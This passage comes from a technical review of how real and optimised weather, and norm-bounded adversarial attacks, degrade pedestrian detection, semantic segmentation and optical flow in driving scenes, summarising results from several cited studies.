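| 100 m | 0.030 | 45.9 | 7.8 | 44.0% |
| 50 m | 0.060 | 27.2 | 7.0 | 25.3% |

The loss in mAP is nearly proportional to β over this range, at 7 points per 0.01. It cannot remain proportional in thicker fog, because at that rate mAP would reach zero at a β of about 0.1.

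*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested a YOLOv5m detector on drones filmed from the ground, at ten fog levels. Its mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, fell from 56.7 in clear images to 37.3 at β = 0.05, 18.8 at 0.07, 6.6 at 0.10 and 2.2 at 0.14, with the decline flattening as the score approached zero.

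In tests by Levy Birkental and colleagues, the detector's performance declined gently at first as fog thickened, then steeply, then levelled off. Per 0.01 of β, it lost about 4 points up to 0.05, 9 or more in each of the next two steps, and less than 2 in each step beyond 0.10. The paper concludes that the loss is steepest at the onset of fog, but its first step is five times as wide as the others. The exact values do not apply to roads, because this fog depends on distance from the centre of the image instead of true distance. Uniform fog did less damage, but the decline was also non-linear.

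None of these averages proves that a detector that loses an object keeps missing it as the fog thickens. If one step of thicker fog made a detector lose the object in 12 of 100 images and find it again in 4 others, the average would still fall by 8 points. Such recoveries are plausible even in uniform fog, because fog can remove a confusing background. At a visibility of 100 metres, a car 20 metres away keeps 55% of its contrast, while a wall 100 metres away keeps 5%. This effect may partly explain why precision in the *FogDrive* test rose slightly in light fog, from 80.8% to 81.8%. Halder and colleagues could have settled this by counting how many objects each detector lost and later found again.

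Rain is different because changing its intensity also changes where the streaks fall. In Halder and colleagues' model, drops too far away to be seen individually act like fog, with transmission exp(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d), where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and d is the distance. The formula gives sensible values only if d is in kilometres, and even 200 millimetres per hour then reduces visibility only to about 275 metres. Most of the irregularity therefore probably comes from the nearer drops, whose streaks may cross a pedestrian at one intensity and miss the same pedestrian at the next.

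In rain of 200 millimetres per hour, every detector lost at least 12% of its clear-weather score, and three lost 25% to 30%. Faster R-CNN was one of the two most robust. These figures roughly substitute for the control missing from Zhai and colleagues' experiment, in which optimised rain removed 92% of a Faster R-CNN's score on KITTI. Extreme but unoptimised rain did far less harm, so either the optimiser added much of the damage or the adversarial streaks were much heavier than real ones. The comparison cannot show which, because the two studies used different renderers and scoring rules.

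To find the lightest rain that can defeat a detector, a test would need to vary both the amount of rain and its placement, trying many random arrangements at each intensity. The share of arrangements that defeat the detector at each intensity would show whether failures in that lightest rain are rare.

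## Worst-case weather against semantic segmentation

A segmenter classifies about two million pixels in a Cityscapes image. An attack that searches for harmful weather has to combine the losses from all these pixels into a single number, and how it combines them determines how much a pedestrian counts relative to the road and the sky. Researchers have studied this choice closely for norm-bounded attacks, but no published attack appears to optimise rain, snow, fog or blur against a semantic segmenter on road scenes. The nearest evidence on weather comes from optical flow, where models also produce an output at every pixel.

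### Why the plain average is a poor target

The simplest choice is the average of the training loss over all pixels. With N for the number of pixels and p₁ to p_N for the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct class at each of them, the attack maximises

L = (1/N) · [ −log p₁ − log p₂ − … − log p_N ]

A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 48 high covers 960 of the roughly 2.1 million pixels in a 2,048 by 1,024 image, or 0.05%. If an attack erases the pedestrian by lowering the probability of "person" from 0.9 to 0.01 at all 960 pixels, the loss at each of them rises by 4.5, but the average loss over the image rises by only 0.002. If road covers 40% of the image, lowering the model's confidence in the road from 99% to 98.5% raises the average loss by as much without changing any labels.

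The loss also has no upper limit. At a pixel that is already wrong, pushing p from 0.01 down to 0.0001 adds another 4.6 to the loss without changing the predicted class. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) explain in *TsallisPGD* that the gradient is also larger at such pixels. In a model with two classes, the gradient at the output is proportional to 1 − p, so a wrong pixel with p = 0.01 contributes about 20 times as much as a correct one with p = 0.95. The attack therefore needs hundreds of steps to flip the pixels the model is confident about. According to Matyasko and colleagues, early attacks of this kind misled researchers into believing that segmenters are inherently more robust than classifiers.

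### Three ways to reweight the pixels

SegPGD, CosPGD and TsallisPGD all build on projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard norm-bounded attack. PGD uses gradient search to change the pixels directly, within the limit ε. They differ from PGD mainly in how much weight they give each pixel.

In *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the attack sorts the pixels into correct and wrong ones at every step. It multiplies the loss of the correct pixels by 1 − λ and that of the wrong ones by λ, where, at step t of T,

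λ = (t − 1) / 2T

In an attack of 20 steps, the weight λ on misclassified pixels is 0 at the first step, 0.25 at the eleventh and 0.475 at the last. The attack therefore starts with only the correctly classified pixels and ends by weighting all pixels almost equally. Ignoring the misclassified pixels throughout works less well, because later changes to the image can make their classifications correct again.

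*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) replaces the sharp split with a smooth weight, the cosine similarity between the model's class probabilities and the correct answer, written as a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other. With two classes, a pixel gets a weight of 0.99 if the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9, 0.71 if the probability is 0.5, and 0.11 if it is 0.1. After 100 attack steps on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, the segmenter DeepLabV3 had an mIoU of 7.0 under plain PGD, 2.2 under SegPGD and almost zero under CosPGD.

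In the example outputs, the other two attacks stopped making progress after relabelling most of the picture as one class that was already in it, so the region belonging to that class stayed correct. On a street, an attack that relabelled everything as "person" would leave the pedestrians correctly labelled.

TsallisPGD has an adjustable parameter, q, and uses the loss

L_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

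This loss multiplies each pixel's gradient under the ordinary loss by p^(1−q). At q = 0 the weight is p, so the wrong pixel in the example above contributes about a fifth as much as the correct one. At q = −2 the attack concentrates on pixels where p is around 0.75, and as q approaches 1 the loss approaches the ordinary one. Matyasko and colleagues found no single value of q that worked best everywhere, so their attack raises q steadily from −2 to 1 as it runs.

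The comparison uses PSPNet, a common segmentation model, in a standard version and a version adversarially trained with DDC-AT. Each attack ran for 300 steps. The table gives the mIoU on Cityscapes after each attack and includes MaskedPGD, an earlier attack that leaves already misclassified pixels out of the loss.

| Model and limit ε | Plain average | SegPGD | CosPGD | MaskedPGD | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
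| Standard (68.6 without attack), 0.25/255 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Standard, 1/255 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DDC-AT (64.7 without attack), 0.25/255 | 34.9 | 34.1 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| DDC-AT, 0.5/255 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 14.0 | 13.9 | 14.1 |
| DDC-AT, 1/255 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

TsallisPGD had the best average rank over 21 settings on three datasets, but on Cityscapes another attack always reduced mIoU at least as much. The attacks in the last three columns differ much less from one another than from the plain average, which at the largest limit leaves the trained model with a score three to four times as high as they do.

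All of these attacks are norm-bounded, with tiny limits. At 0.25/255, no colour value changes by more than a quarter of one brightness level, whereas a snowflake can change a pixel by a hundred levels or more. Saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format would normally round away an attack this small.

The weights would work with a weather renderer because they change only the loss. They would probably make little difference for uniform fog, where the attacker sets only two numbers and thicker fog harms most pixels at once. With thousands of separate snowflakes, the weights would influence which parts of the street they cover.

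An attacker can also target a single class. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) describes a norm-bounded attack on Cityscapes designed to hide every pedestrian and leave the rest of the output unchanged. For road safety, this is a more useful goal than lowering mIoU, and a weather attack could have the same goal.

Testing with a single attack, even a well-weighted one, can make a model look too robust. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten norm-bounded attacks on each image, with ε at 8/255, and kept the worst result. They trained a PSPNet with SegPGD on half-adversarial batches, following the published recipe, and its mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 59.7 to 0.01 under the ten attacks. Gu and colleagues had reported 13.0 for a model trained this way and attacked with 100 steps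 of plain PGD. A model trained only on adversarial images kept an mIoU of 20.3 under the ten attacks, but it scored only 31.2 on clean images, compared with 66.3 for a normally trained model.

### No direct test with weather

In their 2023 overview, Schmalfuss and colleagues list weather attacks on classification, object detection, instance segmentation, human pose estimation and steering, but none on semantic segmentation. The patch-quilting attack is the closest in its choice of images, since it used Cityscapes, but it targeted instance segmenters. The optimised rain of Zhai and colleagues and the optimised haze of *AdvHaze* and *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* did not target semantic segmentation either.

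Two studies of segmenters address parts of this problem. *PEARL* (2023) protects a segmenter with a rain-removal model meant to handle rain streaks and adversarial attacks together. It treats them as two separate kinds of damage, and combining them in one image is not the same as optimising the rain. *Adaptive Sensitivity Analysis for Robust Augmentation against Natural Corruptions in Image Segmentation* (2024) searches for damaging settings. It fits a curve of a segmenter's sensitivity to a distortion at each strength and uses the curve to choose strengths for training. But the search covers only strength, and the distortions it describes include changes of hue and saturation rather than falling rain or snow.

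The evidence on how segmenters perform in bad weather comes from weather that was not optimised to fool them, such as the weather in ACDC's real images. Nobody has measured how much further a segmenter's score would fall if the same amount of rain or snow were arranged to cause the most errors.

Results from norm-bounded attacks cannot replace worst-case weather tests either. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) gives each of 76 trained segmenters one score for the worst of several norm-bounded attacks and another for the worst of 15 random distortions, which include snow, frost, fog and motion blur. On ADE20K, a varied set of indoor and outdoor scenes, the two scores were only loosely related, and only when the attacks limited the total size of the change to the image. Attacks that limited the change at each pixel to 8/255 broke almost every model, so their results could not be used to rank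 the models.

This comparison is limited as evidence about weather because the 15 distortions also include pixelation, JPEG compression and three kinds of noise, and a model's worst score may come from one of those.

### Snow in a three-dimensional scene

In their attack on optical flow, Schmalfuss and colleagues place each snowflake in the three-dimensional scene, so that a nearby flake moves farther across the image than a distant one. Their renderer uses a depth map, which gives the distance to the surface at each pixel, and the camera's position in each of the two frames the model compares.

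The program scatters the flakes at random through the visible space. It draws each one as a randomly rotated image of a particle, shrunk according to distance and blurred as a lens would blur it. It then moves the flake along its path and projects it into both frames. For rain, it replaces each particle with a row of fainter copies along the path, so the streak follows the movement of both the drop and the camera.

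Hiding flakes behind objects posed a problem for the search. A flake is normally either in front of a surface or behind it, and an abrupt switch between the two gives no useful gradient. The renderer instead multiplies the flake by a visibility

v = 1 / (1 + exp(β · (d − D)))

where d is the distance to the flake and D the distance to the surface at that pixel. (This β sets the sharpness of the transition and has nothing to do with haze.) With β = 30, a flake 0.1 units in front of the surface is 95% visible and one 0.1 units behind it is 5% visible. The search uses this soft version to compute gradients, while the finished images use β = 250, which is close to an abrupt switch.

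The attack adjusts each flake's position before and after the fall, its colour and its transparency. For 3,000 flakes, that makes at least 24,000 numbers. Over 750 steps, the attack searches for values that make the model predict no motion anywhere. A penalty discourages moving flakes far from their random starting points, but it is weaker for distant flakes, whose displacement is less visible in the picture.

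### Random against optimised snow

The attacks used frames from Sintel, an animated film that is a standard test for optical flow and comes with exact depth and camera data. The table shows the average shift in estimated motion, in pixels, that each kind of change caused. The last column gives the results for PCFA, a strong norm-bounded attack.

| Model | Random snow, 3,000 flakes | Random snow, 5,000 flakes | Optimised snow, 3,000 flakes | Norm-bounded attack |
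|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 12.0 | 23.4 | 16.8 | 11.8 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 10.3 | 14.6 | 16.3 | 13.8 |
| SpyNet | 6.8 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 7.8 |
| RAFT | 5.0 | 9.8 | 10.3 | 13.0 |
| GMA | 4.1 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 12.8 |
| FlowFormer | 3.3 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 14.7 |

Optimising 3,000 snowflakes multiplied the shift by 1.4 to 2.4. The factor was above 2 for RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer, the three most accurate models, and below 1.6 for the others. A test with random snow alone would therefore make the most accurate models look safer than they are.

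In this experiment, optimising moderate snow did about as much harm as making the snow heavier, as the two snow columns in the middle show. For five of the six models, optimising the flakes did only slightly more harm than adding another 2,000 random ones. For FlowNet2, the extra flakes did clearly more harm.

These figures measure how much the output changed rather than its error. A falling flake really moves, so even a perfect model would change its output wherever a flake is visible. Some of the change under random snow is therefore correct, but the published figures do not measure how much.

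Schmalfuss and colleagues were surprised to find that models with good robustness to small pixel changes were particularly vulnerable to weather. FlowNet2 and FlowFormer show this contrast most clearly, but the other four models fit the pattern less well. SpyNet, the most robust to small changes, did about as well in snow as GMA and RAFT, and FlowNetCRobust, which was designed to be robust, did badly in both tests. Across all six models, the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.3, which is too weak with so few models to show that the two kinds of robustness are opposed.

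The paper's explanation is that accurate models produce finer detail. They detect a flake as a small moving object and confine its motion to a few pixels, whereas coarser models spread the motion over the surroundings. Individual flakes are visible in the outputs of RAFT and FlowFormer, which supports this explanation.

Fog behaved differently from snow. The attack optimised 60 large, soft clouds and shifted the output by 0.7 to 3.4 pixels, depending on the model, while random fog of the same design shifted it by 3.2 to 5.9 pixels. Schmalfuss and colleagues measured the two on different selections of frames, so the drop may mean little. Still, the results give no sign that optimisation made fog more harmful, although they describe it as amplifying the effect of weather in general. This matters for segmentation because researchers simulate fog on Cityscapes more often than any other weather.

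Schmalfuss and colleagues tested only random weather on KITTI's real road scenes. Snow again harmed every model more than rain did. Fog did more harm on KITTI than on Sintel for four of the six models, which the paper attributes to the greater depth of road scenes. In fog, SpyNet's output shifted by 11.5 pixels on KITTI and 5.9 on Sintel.

### Training on random snow

An experiment with three versions of RAFT showed that training with random snow protected the model. The versions were trained with snow on none, half or all of the Sintel frames in one training stage. The shifts below are again in pixels, and the last column gives the share of pixels with a large error on KITTI frames without added weather.

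| Frames with snow | Random snow | Optimised snow | Optimised rain | Optimised fog | Large errors on KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 5.65% |
| Half | 0.9 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 0.9 | 5.54% |
| All | 0.8 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 5.69% |

Training with snow on half of the frames cut the shift by 78% under random snow and 62% under optimised snow, but by only 26% under optimised rain, and it did nothing against fog. It also slightly improved accuracy without added weather, whereas adversarial training often lowers it. Putting snow on every frame brought little further protection and raised the error on Sintel's more realistic frames.

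Retraining helped less against optimised snow than against random snow. The shift under optimised snow was 2.4 times the shift under random snow before retraining and 4.1 times afterwards. The attack used frames from the Sintel training set, so RAFT had already trained on these scenes, half of them with a different scattering of snow. The results for random snow come from unseen scenes, so they are better evidence of general protection.

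Schmalfuss and colleagues did not train a model on optimised snow. They argue against it because optimising snow for one Sintel test set can take several days on a powerful graphics card. It is unknown whether such training would close the remaining gap. They also point out that training on random perturbations does not protect against every attack. FlowFormer was trained with random noise, yet the norm-bounded attack affected it more than any other model.

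### From motion to labels

The problem with averages occurs in both tasks. Agnihotri and colleagues used CosPGD to push RAFT towards a false output on KITTI. After 40 steps, the estimated motion was on average 4.8 pixels from the false target, compared with 7.3 pixels under plain PGD, which left some regions of the picture almost unchanged. The snow attack also minimises a plain average. It could probably do more damage with a better-weighted average, so the optimised column above may understate the worst case.

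Most of the renderer would also work for segmentation. With a single image, the attacker needs a depth map but no camera movement, and each flake has one position instead of two. The attacker can still adjust the flakes' colour and transparency, and adjusting those alone was enough for a strong attack on optical flow. The attack would use the segmenter's loss, weighted in one of the ways described above.

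The effect sizes do not carry over to segmentation, because a shift of 10 pixels has no equivalent in mIoU. Part of the attack's strength also came from moving flakes between the two frames, which would not mislead a segmenter that processes one image at a time. RAFT and GMA were more sensitive to the positions of the flakes than to their colour and transparency.

The advantage of the accurate models is even less certain to carry over to segmentation. An optical flow model can handle a snowflake by reporting its motion correctly. The 19 Cityscapes classes do not include snow, so a segmenter has to label what is behind the flake. If it labels the flake as sky or wall instead, a model that captures fine detail would limit the error to the flake itself. An error of that size is harmless on a nearby bus but could remove much of a pedestrian 20 pixels wide.

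Training on random snow is easier to transfer to segmentation because it needs only a renderer and the existing labels. But RAFT learned to track snow or separate it from the background, while a segmenter would have to learn to ignore it. The RAFT result is therefore not a basis for predicting how many points of mIoU such training would recover.

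## How missed pedestrians and small objects differ from misclassified images

Much of the evidence on adversarial rain, raindrops, blur and haze comes from image classifiers, which have to label every picture. A classifier that fails on a photograph of a pedestrian gives it the wrong label, while a detector may miss the pedestrian and still detect nearby cars correctly. A high success rate against classifiers is therefore a poor guide to how often weather would make a detector miss a pedestrian.

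### From a lower score to a missing object

A classifier picks the class with the highest score. Suppose a clear photograph gets 0.70 for person, 0.20 for post and 0.10 for everything else, and haze changes these scores to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The classifier is still correct because person still has the highest score. But a detector that discards detections scoring below 0.5 would miss the pedestrian after the same drop from 0.70 to 0.45. The attacker doesn't have to make the pedestrian look like anything else, which may be why the blur attacks hid objects more reliably than they relabelled them.

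Recall does not always separate missed objects from misclassified ones. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of why detectors overlook objects, points out that a wrong class or a badly placed box can also leave a real object without a match. If a detector labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, the benchmark counts a missed pedestrian and a false cyclist, although a car should brake for either. Taylor and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping the classes into vehicles, two-wheelers and people, so a truck labelled as a car still counts as found.

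Some missed objects probably do have a box, but its score is too low. *DSD-DA* (2023) sorted the errors of three detectors on Foggy Cityscapes into the six types defined by Bolya and colleagues. The detector trained to give better-placed boxes higher class scores had the fewest plain misses.

Weather also has more chances to cause a failure when an image contains several objects. If a detector finds each of ten road users with a probability of 0.9, and its errors are independent, it finds all ten in only 35% of images. But the attacker has to use the same weather for the whole street. Uniform fog has the same density everywhere, although a snowflake can cover one pedestrian without touching the next.

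### Hiding every pedestrian with one noise pattern

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) illustrates this conflict, although its attack uses norm-bounded noise rather than weather. It describes a single noise pattern that removes pedestrians from a segmenter's output on many Cityscapes images and changes no colour value by more than 10 of 255 levels.

The attack takes the segmenter's own output and replaces each pedestrian with the nearest other label, which gives a target street without people. It then adjusts the noise over 1,700 training images to bring the output closer to these targets. With ω for the weight on pedestrian pixels, it minimises

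ω · (loss on pedestrian pixels) + (1 − ω) · (loss on all other pixels)

The table gives the results on images that the attack had not used.

| Weight ω | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels that keep their label |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

Pedestrians occupy few pixels, so averaging over all pixels gives them little influence, and the unweighted attack hid fewer than half of the pedestrian pixels. Each increase in their weight hid more pedestrians but also changed more of the street around them. The same trade-off appeared on the training images, so the paper attributes it to a pattern with too little freedom or to imperfect optimisation. It also warns that a change that moves the output towards the target at one pixel may move it away from the target at another. Attacks on classifiers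 avoid this conflict because they have essentially one output to change. When the attack could fit new noise to each image, it hid the pedestrians and left the rest of the scene unchanged almost perfectly, so the trade-off came mainly from using one pattern for every image.

Control over the output did not transfer to another network. A related pattern, designed to make the segmenter output one fixed street scene, cut the mIoU of a PSPNet from 75.8 to 8.8, but the PSPNet's output hardly resembled the intended scene, with an IoU of 9.5%. An attacker without access to a model might therefore be able to ruin its output but not to remove only the pedestrians. Optimising weather could involve the same competition between pixels, usually with far fewer parameters to adjust.

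### The same fog at 20 and at 80 metres

Distant pedestrians lose more contrast in the same fog and also look smaller. In an image from a camera with a focal length of f pixels, an object H metres tall and d metres away is f · H / d pixels tall. The table uses a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide, and fog with β = 0.02, one of the levels that *CD-Buffer* (2026) uses on Cityscapes. Visibility in this fog is about 150 metres.

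| Distance | Height | Width | Contrast left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 170 pixels | 50 pixels | 67% |
| 50 m | 68 pixels | 20 pixels | 37% |
| 80 m | 43 pixels | 13 pixels | 20% |

At 80 metres, the pedestrian covers a sixteenth of the image area it covers at 20 metres and has 70% less contrast. Reducing the nearer pedestrian's contrast to 20% as well would require fog four times as thick (β = 0.08). An attacker limited to uniform fog will therefore tend to hide distant people first.

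Rain streaks also make distant pedestrians easier to miss, for a different reason. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* that in rain of 50 millimetres per hour, 98.7% of the drops in their KITTI simulation were within 4 metres of the camera. Nearly all the streaks are therefore in front of both pedestrians. A streak three pixels wide covers 6% of the width of the pedestrian at 20 metres but 24% of the one at 80 metres.

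Small pedestrians are hard to detect even in clear weather. *Too Far to See?* (2017) cites a detector with an average miss rate of 3.3% for pedestrians at least 80 pixels tall and 60.5% for smaller ones. *Understanding the Impact of Image Quality and Distance of Objects* (2022) grouped pedestrians by distance in steps of 10 metres and found that recall fell with distance, though more slowly at higher image resolution. To measure how many distant pedestrians a detector misses because of weather, an experiment has to subtract the misses that occur at the same distance in clear weather.

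*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) varied pedestrian distance and fog density in the CARLA simulator. The detector's average confidence in the pedestrians it found fell with distance, and for distant pedestrians it fell further as the fog thickened. This matches the prediction from the worked example, but the evidence is limited because the simulator has few pedestrian models.

Levy Birkental and colleagues compared detection of small, medium and large drones in fog. In clear images, the three groups scored within about 7 mAP points of one another. As fog increased, detection accuracy fell fastest for medium drones, which scored below small ones from the third fog level. Doubling the input resolution lowered recall for small drones in every condition, perhaps because the detector had trained only at the lower resolution. The fog did not depend on true distance, and the researchers caution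 that they had few very small targets. The result is still evidence against assuming that the smallest objects always fail first.

Missing a distant pedestrian matters more at higher speeds. *Descriptor* (2026), which documents a driving dataset from the sensor maker LYNRED, cites US rules under which a car travelling at 100 km/h must detect a pedestrian at least 50 metres away to brake in time. In two of the datasets the paper examines, more than 35% of the labelled people are at most 29 pixels tall.

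Some benchmarks exclude distant pedestrians. KITTI's moderate and hard levels require a box at least 25 pixels high, as *The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (2020) notes. With KITTI's focal length of about 720 pixels, a 1.7 m pedestrian falls below that height at 49 metres. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) labelled only objects larger than 20 by 20 pixels in its 750 bad-weather images, so that small, ambiguous objects would not distort the comparison between detectors. For the camera in the example, that rule would exclude upright pedestrians from about 50 metres because they are too narrow, so a detector could miss all of them in fog without affecting its score.

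### Losses by class

Few attack papers report scores by class, so most of the evidence about which road users detectors miss comes from weather that nobody optimised against a detector. One example is a 2024 test on KITTI. It lists snow, fog and frost under "black-box attacks", but this report counts its snow as random weather because it came from a standard package of image distortions, which adds snow without using the detector. The test used the lowest of the package's five strengths. The table gives AP in clear images and under this snow.

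| Detector | Cars | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 65.2 → 55.7 | 48.0 → 18.9 | 40.2 → 27.3 |
| YOLOv4 | 80.8 → 63.7 | 44.9 → 19.4 | 55.3 → 27.3 |
| SSD | 82.1 → 73.5 | 46.4 → 20.1 | 42.0 → 33.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 90.3 → 70.5 | 80.2 → 32.5 | 79.6 → 34.3 |
| CenterNet | 92.4 → 83.6 | 86.5 → 65.4 | 68.7 → 47.5 |
| FCOS | 90.3 → 70.5 | 87.7 → 47.1 | 78.2 → 50.8 |

Scores fell from their clear-weather level by 10% to 22% for cars, 24% to 61% for cyclists and 20% to 57% for pedestrians. Under the package's fog, cars again lost the smallest share for all six detectors. Thicker fog over more distant objects cannot explain this, because the package has no depth information and treats near and far objects alike.

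The pattern also appeared under Gaussian noise, which resembles the grain of a poor sensor. All six detectors again lost the smallest share on cars, so the pattern is not specific to weather. Pedestrians and cyclists may be easier to miss under any distortion, because they are narrow or because KITTI contains far fewer of them than cars.

The only optimised attacks in the test were two kinds of adversarial patch, placed in a corner of the image. For five of the six detectors, the weakest setting of random snow lowered mAP more than either patch. Faster R-CNN's mAP, for example, fell from 83.2 to 77.4 under the more harmful patch and to 45.8 in the snow.

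In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors in real weather. They trained the detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and ran them on ACDC without further training. The table shows the share of AP, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, that the detectors lost for each class relative to clear BDD100K images. Each range covers the five detectors.

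| Class | Training examples | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 139,549 | 0–11% | 6–15% | under 1% | 22–34% |
| Person | 16,784 | 9–13% | 21–27% | 1–11% | 35–49% |
| Truck | 7,424 | 0–12% | 2–39% | 24–40% | 73–91% |
| Bus | 2,732 | 0% | 51–68% | 45–66% | 77–88% |

Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses on pedestrians partly to their small size. But size cannot be the main factor across classes, because buses are the largest objects in the table and had the largest losses in rain and snow. The number of training examples fits the results better. In snow, the fewer training examples a class had, the larger its loss. In the KITTI test, cyclists were the rarest class and had the largest proportional loss for five of the six detectors.

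The change of country may add to the losses on buses, since BDD100K shows American roads and ACDC shows Swiss ones. Some figures are also based on very few objects, with 23 buses in fog and 22 trucks at night.

The zeros for fog may understate its harm, because the comparison changes the dataset and its objects along with the weather. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) found that ACDC's clear images contain more small objects than its bad-weather images, and the paper's detectors even scored worse on the clear ones. Large, nearby objects in the foggy images could therefore offset much of the damage from fog.

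### Recall and false alarms in real bad weather

Mahin and colleagues also report recall and precision, which help to distinguish missed objects from false detections. The table gives recall, then precision, in per cent, for two of the five detectors.

| Detector and class | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m, persons | 55 / 75 | 45 / 72 | 42 / 72 | 47 / 81 | 36 / 74 |
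| YOLO11m, cars | 76 / 85 | 76 / 84 | 74 / 76 | 77 / 82 | 60 / 69 |
| Faster R-CNN, persons | 59 / 35 | 53 / 33 | 48 / 28 | 56 / 32 | 39 / 31 |
| Faster R-CNN, cars | 81 / 48 | 83 / 35 | 79 / 26 | 84 / 28 | 69 / 18 |

In rain, YOLO11m mostly failed on people by missing them. Its recall for people was 13 points lower than in clear weather, while its precision was only 3 points lower, so the boxes it did draw around people were about as reliable as in clear weather.

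Faster R-CNN found nearly as many cars in rain as in clear weather, but its false alarms rose from about one per correctly detected car to almost three, and to more than four at night. AP alone would not distinguish these extra false alarms from missed cars.

The drone results of Levy Birkental and colleagues also point to missed objects in fog. Their detector lost recall and confidence, but the boxes it still produced stayed in place. From about the fourth fog level, it made no correct detections with high confidence. Taylor and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a version of Faster R-CNN missed 58.1% of the objects in BDD images at its chosen threshold, while only 13.2% of its reported boxes were false. That test counted a box as correct at an IoU of just 0.1, so loosely placed boxes explain little of the gap between the two rates.

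In a November 2026 study, Taylor and colleagues examined how many of these misses a lower threshold could recover. They set a limit of 20% missed objects for YOLOv8x on DAWN, a collection of real traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. With one threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. Using a separate threshold for each type of weather reduced misses to between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

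That is far fewer than the 43 to 117 false alarms per image that the same limit produced on BDD100K at night. Lowering the score threshold can recover the pedestrian whose score fell from 0.70 to 0.45, but it cannot recover every object. Even when the researchers kept boxes with scores as low as 0.001, the detector had no matching box for 11% to 18% of objects.

Taylor and colleagues propose choosing the price of a miss instead of a miss limit. Let λ be the number of false alarms that a user would accept to avoid one miss, and p the estimated probability that a box contains a real object. Keeping the box costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp. The system should therefore keep the box when

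p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 10, the rule keeps any box with at least a 9.1% chance of being real. It depends on accurate probabilities, but fog distorts the estimates. Among boxes in DAWN fog with an estimated probability near 9.1%, 17% were real. The rule would therefore discard some boxes worth keeping. This is the same threshold problem, except that the system understates a probability rather than a raw score.

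Optimised weather could make a detector miss an object either by pushing its score below the confidence threshold or by leaving no box at all. Lowering the threshold would recover some objects in the first case, but the second requires retraining, a better image or another sensor. Readers can't tell which kind of miss occurred from attack papers that report only mAP.

### Detection and segmentation in the same rain

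Tremblay and colleagues extended Halder and colleagues' rain and fog study and compared several tasks. They report that rendered rain cut performance by about 15% for object detection and 60% for semantic segmentation. The two experiments differ in almost everything except the renderer, so these figures do not establish that segmentation is four times as fragile.

| | Detection | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
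| Images | 7,481 from KITTI | 2,995 from Cityscapes |
| Models | Six detectors | Six segmenters |
| What the score covers | Boxes around cars and pedestrians | Labels of pixels |
| Simulated exposure | 2 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds |
| Simulated speed of the car | Measured, or up to 100 km/h | Up to 50 km/h |

A falling drop leaves a streak two and a half times as long with an exposure of 5 milliseconds as with 2 milliseconds, so the segmenters' images probably contained longer streaks at the same rainfall.

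Detection and segmentation scores also respond differently to the same error. If rain streaks make a segmenter mislabel half of a car's pixels, all of those pixels count against the segmentation score. A detector that still draws a roughly correct box may get full credit at lenient IoU thresholds, such as the lower end of the 0.1 to 0.9 range that Tremblay and colleagues averaged over. Rain over an empty road can lower the segmentation score, but it doesn't affect the detection score unless the detector reports a false object. When a distant pedestrian is missed, the detection score counts a whole missed object, while the segmentation score counts only a few hundred wrong pixels.

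*Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) tests both tasks on Cityscapes and has the same difficulty. Training on rendered rain helped segmentation mostly on surfaces such as road and sidewalk, while the detector covers only eight classes of objects, including cars, people and bicycles. Using the same dataset for both tasks therefore isn't enough to make the results comparable. A fairer comparison would score both models on the same pedestrians and count how many each one misses.

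The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In rain of 200 millimetres per hour, the segmenter ESPNet lost 85% of its score and fell from the top three to last place. The worst-affected detector lost about 30%.

Tremblay and colleagues' test on real photographs gives no evidence that segmentation is more fragile than detection. On nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, the detector YOLOv2 scored 55% lower on rainy images than on clear ones (11.1 versus 24.7), and the segmenter PSPNet scored 54% lower (18.7 versus 40.8). The paper's text gives different detection scores, 32.5 on clear images and 16.3 on rainy ones, which is a loss of 50%.

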